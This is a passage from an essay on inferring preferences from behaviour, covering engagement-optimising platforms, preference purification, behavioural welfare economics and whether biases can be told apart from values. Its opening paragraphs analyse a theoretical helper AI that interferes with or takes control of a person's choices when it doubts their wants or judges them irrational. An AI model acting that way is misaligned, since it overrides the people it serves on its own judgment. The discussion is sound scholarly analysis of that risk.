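The helper chooses Rᵃ, so it can pick wants that are extremely easy to satisfy. Suppose the person can get at most 5 under R, because what they want is hard to achieve, but 1,000 under Rᵃ. If the forced behaviour is still worth 4 under R, interfering has an expected total of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 4 = 13.96, so the helper interferes. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs a very small probability.

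When the person is irrational, the helper can gain by taking control even without this doubt about their wants. If someone's own planning gets them 3 out of a possible 5, a helper that knows R perfectly can gain 2 by taking control. Arguably, R should include most people's desire to run their own lives. Armstrong and Mindermann's model can't include it, because they define R to give an action the same reward whether or not somebody forced it. Their argument therefore applies to helpers that ignore how a result comes about, but not to every helper that knows what people want.

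### Why longer sessions can mean less value

Real platforms don't have a list of each user's preferences, so they rely on engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can harm users even if the platform cares only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

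The model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self, called system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking self, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it foresees what system 1 will do.

Each item is worth v to system 2 until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere. The probability that an item appeals to system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. On average,

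session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

value to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that system 2 wants, and the second covers the items the user consumes after system 2 no longer wants more. The table gives examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the app | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
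| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better content | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 6/7 | 5 | 6 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the second version from the third. If it keeps making the app more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly stops visiting, because a visit to the last version would be worth 5 − 6 = −1.

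Content that appeals to system 1 may also be better, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The value to system 2 then peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and the average session is 6 items long. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 14 items and their value to system 2 has fallen to 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. The results depend on this normative assumption. If we also counted system 1's enjoyment, and each of the four unwanted items in the third version gave 2 units of it, the session would be worth 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, the same as with better content.

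### Engagement compared with what users say

Platforms can also ask their users what they want. Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or implicit feedback? Engagement or satisfaction?*, compared clicks with people's ratings in a field experiment. According to Gorman and Armstrong, the team treated clicks as revealed preferences and ratings as stated preferences. They found that people made some clicks because they were having trouble finding the information they wanted, which they called "negative engagement". A system that maximised clicks would make this trouble worse.

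Gorman and Armstrong present the experiment as a real example of exploited irrationality, but the users may not have been irrational. Somebody who clicks through six pages to find a bus timetable may be planning perfectly well on a badly designed site. In that case, the mistake is the assumption that people click only on what they want.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set controls for the user's own choice of whom to follow. For every tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

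Users rated the tweets in Twitter's engagement-based feed only slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. That feed therefore serves people better if measured by time spent, but not if measured by their ratings, which were about the same overall and lower for political tweets.

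Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political sides than the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Wanting to hear mainly from one's own side may be a bias, but people endorse it when asked, so it counts as a preference under this measure. Milli and colleagues suggest that it may involve deliberate choice as well as impulse.

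The method has other limits. The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user, and engagement-based ranking had selected around half of them. People may have tired of the questions, or given answers that made them look better. The question was also about tweets of a certain kind in general, so someone could reasonably say they don't want angry political tweets in their feed and still be glad to have read a particular one.

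*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a more abstract measure of what people want. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. They used a language model to identify the values posts expressed, then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in their feed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

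People's values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the content they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People who argue with posts they object to may therefore be shown more of them, and argue more. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If their figure of 6.8% for replies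 refers to these, there were only about 65 replies. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

Replying to an objectionable post isn't necessarily an error either. A person who values tolerance may reply to an intolerant post because of that value. A low correlation between someone's values and the posts they reply to could mean that they lost their temper, or that they were defending their beliefs. If they were defending their beliefs, their planner made no error, and the algorithm is wrong to treat the reply as a request for more such posts.

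### Screen time that people would cut in advance

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, measured overuse by comparing the time people spent with the time they would choose for themselves in advance. Their experiment followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

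The economists offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They also gave a random 60% of participants an app for setting daily limits, with changes taking effect the next day. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. The limits cut it by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and at the end, 78% of people with the app were still using limits that would have restricted their original use. They set limits without being paid to, which is good evidence that many people want less screen time than they end up having.

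To turn these results into an estimate of overuse, Allcott and colleagues needed a model. In advance, a person values x hours of use at u(x). When the time comes, they choose as if its value were

u(x) + γx,

where γ is the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. The payments reveal how strongly use responds to money. If the response is a straight line, cutting daily use by a full hour would take a payment of 2.50 × 60/56, or about $2.68 for each hour. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes. A price of 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour, would have had the same effect, so this is their estimate of γ.

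Allcott and colleagues then allowed for habit. People who had received the payments still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. In the model, using the apps today makes a person want them more tomorrow, so the effect of removing temptation grows over time. They estimate that removing it would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the original 153. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by the same economists, puts the reduction at about one-third.

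About half of this estimate comes from the assumptions about habit, since the 24.3 minutes alone would be 16%. Those assumptions imply that the effect of the limits would grow during the experiment, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

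They also assume that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. Most people could postpone a limit after a delay, so some temptation probably remained, which would make 31% too low. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits and encouraged them to match their ideal screen time, so some may have set limits they wouldn't otherwise have wanted. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most of them were using their phones more than usual.

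The estimate assumes that people are right about what they want when they set a limit, and in error when they later reach for the phone. Asking participants how much they want to cut back gives a lower figure. At the start, 42% said they used their phone the right amount. Nearly all the rest said they used it too much, and on average they wanted to cut their use by 34%. That is a reduction of about 20% across all participants, although it covers the whole phone and not just the six kinds of app. The results for happiness are weaker still, because neither the payments nor the limits had a statistically significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

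The overuse also looks much smaller in money than in minutes. Leaving habit aside, Allcott and colleagues calculate the loss as half of 24.3/60 hours × $1.09 an hour, or about $0.22 a day. They take half because the first excess minutes are worth almost as much to the person as what they would otherwise do, and only the last ones fall short by the full $1.09 an hour. Over three weeks the loss comes to $4.62, close to the $4.20 that participants were willing to give up on average to keep the limits for that long. A planner can therefore deviate a good deal from rational behavior while causing the person little regret, though Allcott and colleagues warn that they don't know how the losses would build up over a longer period.

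## Whether a person has purified preferences to recover

Allcott and colleagues treated the limits people set in advance as what they wanted, and the extra minutes as errors. Many welfare economists divide behaviour in the same way. Traditionally, they judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they infer from choices. When a person's choices contradict each other, they have to decide which ones reflect the person's preferences. Behavioural economists often treat the contradictions as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that people may have no purified preferences to recover.

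Purified preferences appeal to policy makers because they make intervention look less paternalistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised "nudges", which change how people see their options without removing any. They say nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. A government that corrects a mistake can claim to be helping people get what they already want, unlike a parent who overrules a two-year-old's real wish for more chocolate.

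The claim that a person has purified preferences to recover is sometimes easy to accept. For example, energy suppliers may sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues are willing to call this a mistake because it is safe to assume that customers prefer to pay less for the same thing.

Other cases have no such obvious ranking. In one experiment, some students named the smallest amount of money they would take instead of a coffee mug, while others were given a mug and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with money, but the median was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were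 probably hungry, than after lunch. The time of the decision seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't tell us whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

### Purifying a patient's choices

The economists Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker designed a purification method for cases such as when a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict each other. Bleichrodt and his colleagues assume that maximising expected reward is the right standard. They first fit cumulative prospect theory to the answers. In this theory, people treat a probability p as if it were some other number w(p), and losses weigh more than gains. The economists then keep the patient's values for the outcomes but replace w(p) with p and remove the extra weight on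 losses.

Infante and colleagues consider what this method would do to the Allais choices. As an illustration, suppose that winning nothing is worth 0 to someone, a million is worth 1 and five million is worth 1.3. Prospect theory values a gamble at

w(chance of at least a million) × 1 + w(chance of five million) × 0.3.

Let w(0.99) be 0.91, w(0.11) be 0.20 and w(0.10) be 0.19. In the first choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.97. In the second, the safer option is worth 0.20 and the riskier one about 0.25. This person therefore chooses as Allais would have. With the true probabilities, the first gamble is worth 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02, which is more than the certain million, and the riskier option is still better in the second choice. Under this method, taking the certain million was therefore the mistake.

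Savage removed the same contradiction in the opposite way. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed prize for a 10 in 11 chance of one five times as large. He wouldn't, so he kept his first choice and changed the second. Infante and colleagues don't object to his reflections, but they see no reason to think that these led to the uniquely correct answer, since he had only used a third inclination to settle a conflict between two others.

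They also doubt that the method corrects any error. People who make the Allais choices know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. Saying that these people behave as if they had the probabilities wrong only describes their choices and doesn't identify a mistake in their reasoning.

### Joe and SuperReasoner

Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Sunstein and Thaler advise her to choose the arrangement that makes the customers best off. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

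Infante and colleagues test this standard on a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter, and would pay slightly extra for it. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. On Sunstein and Thaler's account, SuperReasoner's choices reveal what Joe really prefers. This helps the director only if those choices don't depend on how the counter is arranged.

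A person might not have purified preferences to recover. The economist Michael Bacharach pointed out that decision theory doesn't specify which options count as the same. Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back" one day, and between "the fruit at the front" and "the cake at the back" on another. If he prefers the item at the front each time, his preferences contradict each other only if a theorist decides that position is irrelevant.

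Suppose SuperReasoner agrees that position is irrelevant. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would improve his health, but these facts may not determine how much health a given pleasure is worth. If they don't, he has no overall preference between the two, but he still feels Joe's inclination towards the food at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by acting on that inclination.

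If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap with a ranking of his own, perhaps an arbitrary one, and the director would learn nothing about Joe from it. The threat of a money pump does not show that a rational person needs such a ranking. Someone who never swaps anything will keep cake if given cake and fruit if given fruit. No single ranking explains this behaviour if they care only about the food, but nobody can drain their money through a series of swaps.

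This argument depends on supposing that Joe's values leave the choice open, which Infante and colleagues don't show to be true of any real customer. They do show that someone could reason perfectly and still choose according to the display, so an economist can't infer an error from the display's effect alone. Joe might still have a settled preference for fruit that he often fails to act on.

Infante and colleagues think that economists overlook this possibility because they implicitly picture a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information, miscalculates and fails to carry out its decisions. Purification is then an attempt to infer the agent's preferences despite the shell's errors.

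Psychologists explain Joe's choices without such an agent. Prominent food gets more attention, so its attractions count for more when he decides. The explanation is the same whichever food he takes. Some psychologists separate a reflective system 2 from the impulsive system 1, but system 2 probably evolved later, as an addition. Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that it can produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

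### Hausman's reply and the mirror

Hausman agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that Joe would prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake. He also thinks the Allais choices are a misleading test of purification, because some theories of rational choice defend them.

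In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that by an inner rational agent they mean only an assumed capacity to form coherent preferences by error-free reasoning. They argue that Hausman still relies on this capacity. Their fuller version of Joe cares about health and appearance, but also about small pleasures. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, and believes life should leave some room for spontaneity.

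When this Joe looks at his waistline in a mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman needs a reason to trust Joe's judgment at the mirror over his judgment at the counter. Asking Joe which judgment reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when he gives it.

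If Joe regretted the cake in almost every situation except at the counter, most people would probably agree with Hausman. Regret in many situations is better evidence of a settled preference than regret in front of one mirror. But an observer who counts situations this way is making a normative assumption and must also decide which situations to count.

*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) offers another reason to take sides, based on what it calls values-based preferences and on people's ability to choose according to their plans. If Joe has planned to eat fruit because he values his health, the plan can be the standard for judging what he does at the counter. The article accepts that this doesn't work for every choice. The fuller version of Joe would also still have to decide whether today is a good day for an exception.

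### The nearest coherent Joe

Defenders of purification can avoid the inner agent by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. A preference is procedurally rational if the person formed it by correct reasoning. Structural rationality concerns only whether a person's preferences, beliefs and intentions fit together, however they arose. For example, someone who intends to buy an apple and believes they must go to the market to get one is structurally irrational if they don't intend to go.

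On the structural account, Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise differ as little as possible from the real Joe's. Suppose the real Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires fruit, and intends to have cake. Replacing his intention to have cake with an intention to have fruit makes his attitudes coherent, even if no hidden part of him wanted fruit all along.

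However, Joe would also become coherent if he stopped intending to stay healthy. Each repair changes one intention, so neither is obviously closer to the real Joe. Dropping that intention might conflict with his other plans, which would be a reason to keep it. If the two repairs were still tied, defenders could appeal to the widely shared belief that health is good for people. This would break the tie, but the advice to eat fruit would then come partly from that belief and not only from Joe.

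The imaginary Joe's preferences also aren't the real Joe's, so it isn't obvious why satisfying them would do the real Joe any good. Hausman can answer this because he treats preferences as evidence of what is good for someone and denies that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. A coherent Joe's preferences might be good evidence about the real Joe's welfare even though nobody has them. Economists who equate welfare with satisfied preferences can't use this answer. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) defends a version of their view against the inner-agent objection, among others.

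### Welfare economics without hidden preferences

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to do without hidden preferences. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, says their criterion respects choice directly, without unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the arrangement of the counter, which may affect a choice but which the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare. They discard choices that the person made while misinformed or otherwise impaired. One option is then unambiguously better than another if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

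Suppose the cafeteria also sells dry biscuits, and Joe never takes one when he could have cake or fruit. Cake and fruit are then unambiguously better for him than biscuits. He sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, so the criterion doesn't rank those two, and Bernheim and Rangel tell the planner to accept the ambiguity. If the planner learned that Joe took the cake only because a label wrongly called it sugar-free, the planner would discard those choices and could conclude that fruit is better for him.

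The criterion is cautious, so it can give a planner little guidance. Watching Joe in a new situation can remove a ranking between two foods, but it can never restore one that he has already contradicted. The criterion is therefore most likely to give no ranking for choices that people make very inconsistently, even though that inconsistency is why those choices most need a policy.

Infante and colleagues consider this approach similar to purification, because it discards impaired choices and then relies on preferences that don't vary with the context. Sugden repeated the criticism in a later book. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) agrees with much of Sugden's case but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives it.

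Thoma begins with a dilemma for the view that people have complete and consistent hidden preferences. If these preferences exist in people's minds, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for people who make the Allais choices. If they are only the preferences that people would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything ever published might have no wish to read, but that is no reason to think an ignorant person doesn't want to learn.

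Thoma's solution is to stop treating preferences between options as basic. People have more fundamental desires, such as those for health and for tasty food, and form preferences between options by combining them. A preference can then be mistaken by the person's own standards. Thoma finds this view in Bernheim's later work, on which a choice counts as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding.

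When Joe's choice between cake and fruit varies with the display and he has misunderstood nothing, Thoma concludes that his desires are too imprecise to rank the two, and that either choice is a permissible way of combining those desires. His consistent rejection of the biscuits suggests that his desires are precise enough to rank them last. The criterion can therefore give weight to his consistent choices without assuming that an inner agent made them.

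Sugden's own solution is to stop ranking options for people and judge policies by how much opportunity they provide. Adding an option to someone's menu always counts as an improvement. One difficulty is that opening a tobacconist next door to a smoker who wants to quit then counts as an improvement, even if the smoker asks the council to stop it. Bernheim's (2021) *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* answers Sugden's criticisms and sets out limitations of his alternative.

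Thoma also acknowledges a difficulty with her own approach. It allows a planner to overrule people who are wrong about how to get what they want, but not people who are wrong about what is good for them. She asks why, if the planner should defer to the second group out of respect for their autonomy, it shouldn't also defer to the first.

### Which values the economist brings

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists have to say openly which values they rely on when choices conflict. They formalise three:

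- **Normative individualism.** One option can be better for a person than another only if the person would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if they would choose it in every context.
- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for the person is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty.** Whatever the person chooses in a context is better for them in that context.

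Consumer sovereignty, context-independence and normative individualism all agree for a person whose choices never vary with the context. But Joe chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, so consumer sovereignty implies that each is better when it is at the front. Context-independence rules this out, so an economist can't accept both principles. Normative individualism permits either ranking of cake and fruit, because Joe chooses each of them in some context.

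Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define a context as whatever influences a choice but seems irrelevant to the theorist, who may be wrong about what is relevant. They imagine a voter who supports a politician without knowing that he manipulates social media. A theorist might think the voter would care about this, but the voter might consider it an acceptable way to win an election.

They also compare combining a person's choices in different contexts to combining the votes of several people. Suppose Joe prefers cake to fruit to yoghurt in the morning, fruit to yoghurt to cake at noon, and yoghurt to cake to fruit in the evening. Cake beats fruit at two of the three times, fruit beats yoghurt at two, and yoghurt beats cake at two. Letting the majority of contexts decide would therefore give Joe a circular preference.

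Lecouteux and Mitrouchev write that normative individualism is arguably the most desirable of these values. They warn that economists who define welfare in advance may violate it. To keep normative individualism while allowing for people's errors, they propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy.

### What the planner model has to assume

Much of the inner-agent critique doesn't apply to the model of planners and reward functions. The model needs only a mapping from rewards to behaviour, and its perfectly rational planner needn't exist in anyone's head. Infante and colleagues also object that economists never specify the correct reasoning that should produce purified preferences. The planner model does define correct planning, which starts from a person's wants rather than producing them.

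Even if a person has purified preferences, an observer still has to identify them. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) argues that behavioural welfare economists can't treat preferences merely as dispositions, because they have to separate wants from errors of deliberation, and he distinguishes an algebraic from an algorithmic level of analysis. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs give a related reason to look beyond behaviour. But an observer who examines the steps of someone's reasoning needs the kind of psychological evidence that Infante and colleagues find missing.

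Their argument about SuperReasoner is a more serious problem for the model, because a reward function consists of numbers. Of any two totals, one is larger or they are equal, so the model leaves no room for a person whose wants don't rank two options. Joe's small extra payment shows why a tie won't do. Let c be his reward for cake, f his reward for fruit, and 0.1 the reward he gives up by paying extra. If he makes the best choice each time, then

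c − 0.1 ≥ f when the cake is at the front, and

f − 0.1 ≥ c when the fruit is at the front.

Adding these gives −0.2 ≥ 0, which is impossible. If c and f don't depend on the display, at least one of his choices must be an error.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, c and f can depend on the display, because a situation can include the arrangement of the counter. But an observer who always allows this can explain every effect of context as a change in what the person wants, and will never find an error. To call an effect of the display an error, the observer has to assume that the display doesn't matter to Joe. The table sets out the choices.

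| What the observer assumes about Joe | Reward function | Joe's errors |
|---|---|---|
| The display changes what he wants | Favours whatever is at the front | None |
| He wants cake | Favours cake everywhere | Taking the fruit |
| He wants fruit | Favours fruit everywhere | Taking the cake |
| His wants don't settle the matter | Several functions, some favouring each food | None that these choices reveal |

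The last row requires a change to the model. Suppose cake scores 4 for taste and 1 for health, and fruit scores 1 for taste and 3 for health. If taste has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, cake is worth 1 + 3w and fruit is worth 3 − 2w, so cake is better when w is above 0.4. If Joe's desires only narrow w to between 0.3 and 0.6, neither food is better on every permissible weighting. A stale cake that scores 2 for taste and 1 for health is worse than the fresh one on every permissible weighting, so choosing it at the same price would still be an error.

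With a range of reward functions, regret is also a range. Joe's regret is between 0 and 0.5 if he takes the cake and between 0 and 1 if he takes the fruit. Anyone who wants a single figure for his irrationality has to choose a weight that his desires don't determine.

The model also assumes that the reward function exists before planning begins. If Joe works out how much he values health only while he stands at the counter, as people in anchoring experiments may do with the value of a product, his planning partly determines the reward function that it is supposed to take as input. Thoma's approach reduces the problem by putting Joe's lasting desires in the reward function and leaving the comparison of cake and fruit to the planner, but it still assumes that those desires already exist.

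If Infante and colleagues are right about Joe, then someone who uses the planner model to find errors has to give up at least one of three premises. Giving up completeness seems to do the least damage, since a range of reward functions can still identify the stale cake as a mistake. Giving up context-independence means counting the effect of the display as something Joe wants. The third premise is that the reward function was in Joe to begin with. Infante and colleagues call giving this up regularisation, and compare it to an economic model that assigns every worker one home although some workers have two and others have none. A doctor could use a tidied-up set of preferences to choose a treatment without claiming that the patient had ever held them. Armstrong comes close to this position when he makes normative assumptions part of the definition of a reward function. But an observer who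 gives up the third premise can no longer present a departure from the reward function as a discovery about the person.

The critics can't draw the stronger conclusion that people never have preferences before they choose if they also accept that customers who choose an expensive tariff have made a mistake. To say that Joe has no preference between cake and fruit, they would need evidence that his values don't settle the question, because a man who wanted fruit but was easily distracted would behave the same way at the counter.

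## Whether biases and values are distinct in the human mind

Even someone whose wants are perfectly settled, unlike Joe's, might not have biases that are distinct from those wants. People who say that biases and values are inseparable may mean any of four things:

- Nobody can tell which is which.
- There is no fact about which is which.
- Biases and values change each other.
- People endorse some of their biases, which makes those biases part of their values.

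Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Suppose a mother pays for her son's violin lessons only because she hopes he will get into a conservatoire. He has no chance without lessons, and an impartial listener would give him a 10% chance with them. The most she would sacrifice for the lessons is worth 50 to her. She may think his chance is 50% and value his success at 100 (0.5 × 100 = 50), or she may know his chance is 10% and value his success at 500 (0.1 × 500 = 50). She has made no mistake on the second explanation, but on the first the lessons are worth only 10 (0.1 × 100), so sacrificing 50 for them loses her 40 on average.

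### Not being able to tell

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is the best argument that nobody can tell bias from value. The mother's behaviour fits both explanations, and watching her make other choices helps only if we assume something about how the choices are connected. Suppose she refuses to sacrifice 300 for a guaranteed place. If a place is worth the same to her however he gets it, then his success is worth less than 300 to her, and she must think his chance is above 50/300, or about 17%, which would make her too optimistic. But she might refuse because she wants him to earn the place.

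This limits what observers can learn, but there may still be a fact that they can't discover. For example, a definite number of people crossed London Bridge on a particular day in 1700, even though nobody knows what that number was.

Observers can also assume that people are resource-rational, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests, so that many of their biases are shortcuts. People may exaggerate the chance of extreme events because they think through only a few possibilities, and they may act out of habit because planning takes effort. An observer who expects shortcuts has a reason to reject the self-defeating planner, which uses a lot of computation to find the worst action.

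The paper claims only that this may avoid the ambiguity. Someone who wanted only to do exactly what they do would also be using their brainpower sensibly, so the assumption doesn't rule out every absurd explanation. The paper also recommends giving more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. This would often be reasonable, but a mother who is determined to believe in her son may spend the extra time looking for reasons to believe in him.

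### Whether there is a fact to find

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis give reasons to doubt that there is always a fact about whether something is a bias or a value. Davidson explains an action by pairing a belief with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch controls it. Neither the belief nor the desire explains the action alone, because someone who wants light but thinks the switch rings a bell won't flip it. An interpreter therefore has to ascribe beliefs and desires together, and can't identify the desires first and look for errors afterwards. Ascribing them together is possible only if the interpreter presumes that the person is broadly rational.

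Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains Lewis's version with an ordinary man called Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl, including how his body works, how his ancestors evolved and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. We know nothing about his thoughts or what his words mean, and have to work out what he believes and wants.

Lewis's answer starts from the everyday theory people use to understand each other, which holds that people mostly act sensibly given what they believe and want, and mostly believe what their senses give them reason to believe. Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever states of his make this theory true or nearly true. Lewis often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, and wrote: "Maybe it divides into contentful snippets, maybe not." He also thought that the everyday theory doesn't settle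 many unusual cases.

On this view, if both explanations of the mother fit everything about her equally well, no hidden fact makes one of them correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a broader thesis, that there is never a unique correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

Even so, Lewis's view allows for facts about error. He compared ascribing beliefs and desires to measuring temperature. A warm day is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is the real one, but a boiling kettle is hotter than a fridge on both scales. Similarly, if the mother overestimates her son on every acceptable interpretation, then she overestimates him, even if the interpretations differ on how much.

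Lewis also presumed only what he called "near-enough rationality", which Elliott explains as people being more rational than not, with room for mistakes. This rules out a planner that always does the worst thing available, but not one that short-sightedly stays up too late. Because Lewis allowed himself to use all the physical facts, he could in principle distinguish two people who behave identically but whose brains work differently.

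Philosophers also dispute whether the presumption of rationality tells us anything about minds. *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* reports that many philosophers accept that thought requires rationality, and reviews some objections. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions the force of Davidson's arguments, which draw conclusions about thought itself from what an interpreter has to do. A codebreaker has to assume that a message makes sense, but the message may still be gibberish. Defenders can reply that a message has an author who knows whether it makes sense, whereas having a belief is nothing more than being interpretable in the right way. If they are right, the question of whether something is a bias or a value has no answer in some borderline cases. It would take a further argument to show that the same is true of clear cases, such as accidentally paying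 more for an identical product.

### Wants that distort beliefs

The claim that biases and values change each other is about causes. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay by the AI company Conjecture, proposes something different, that values, beliefs and decision-making are entangled and don't exist independently. It begins with the way people resist evidence that threatens their political values. The usual picture treats a person's values, beliefs and method of making decisions as independent, and treats this resistance as noise added to them. Conjecture objects that this picture needs a new correction for every bias psychologists find, that there are a great many biases, and that a model which needs correcting whenever it fails is probably wrong.

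In its other example, someone describes an idea for a new tool to a colleague, who asks who would use it and whether there is a better way to do the same thing. The questions are hard to take because the person both believes the tool would be useful and likes the idea for being their own.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that desires affect beliefs. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, reports that people tend to seek, believe and remember information that makes them seem smarter, healthier and more socially desirable. Their moral judgements can also bias their views about whether a legal procedure was fair. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* describes people who lie to make money, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If we asked these people how much they value honesty, their answers might reflect this flattering belief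 as much as the value itself.

However, one thing can affect another and still be distinct from it, as fear is distinct from the heart rate it raises. To say that somebody's politics made them misjudge the evidence, we have to separate their politics from what the evidence supports. Conjecture's essay itself recommends working to untangle one's model of reality from one's emotions and values.

The complaint about patches is harder to dismiss, since a model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any behaviour. But Conjecture doesn't offer a rival model that makes more accurate predictions with fewer parts, and "everything is entangled" is compatible with even more behaviour than a list of biases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a similar worry, that any bias missing from a list will mislead observers who rely on it. The paper's assumption of resource rationality is a better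 response, because researchers can derive many biases from one principle, predict new ones and check whether people have them. The principle may not cover the mother, though, since an accurate estimate of her son's chances would take her no more effort than an inflated one.

### Biases that people endorse

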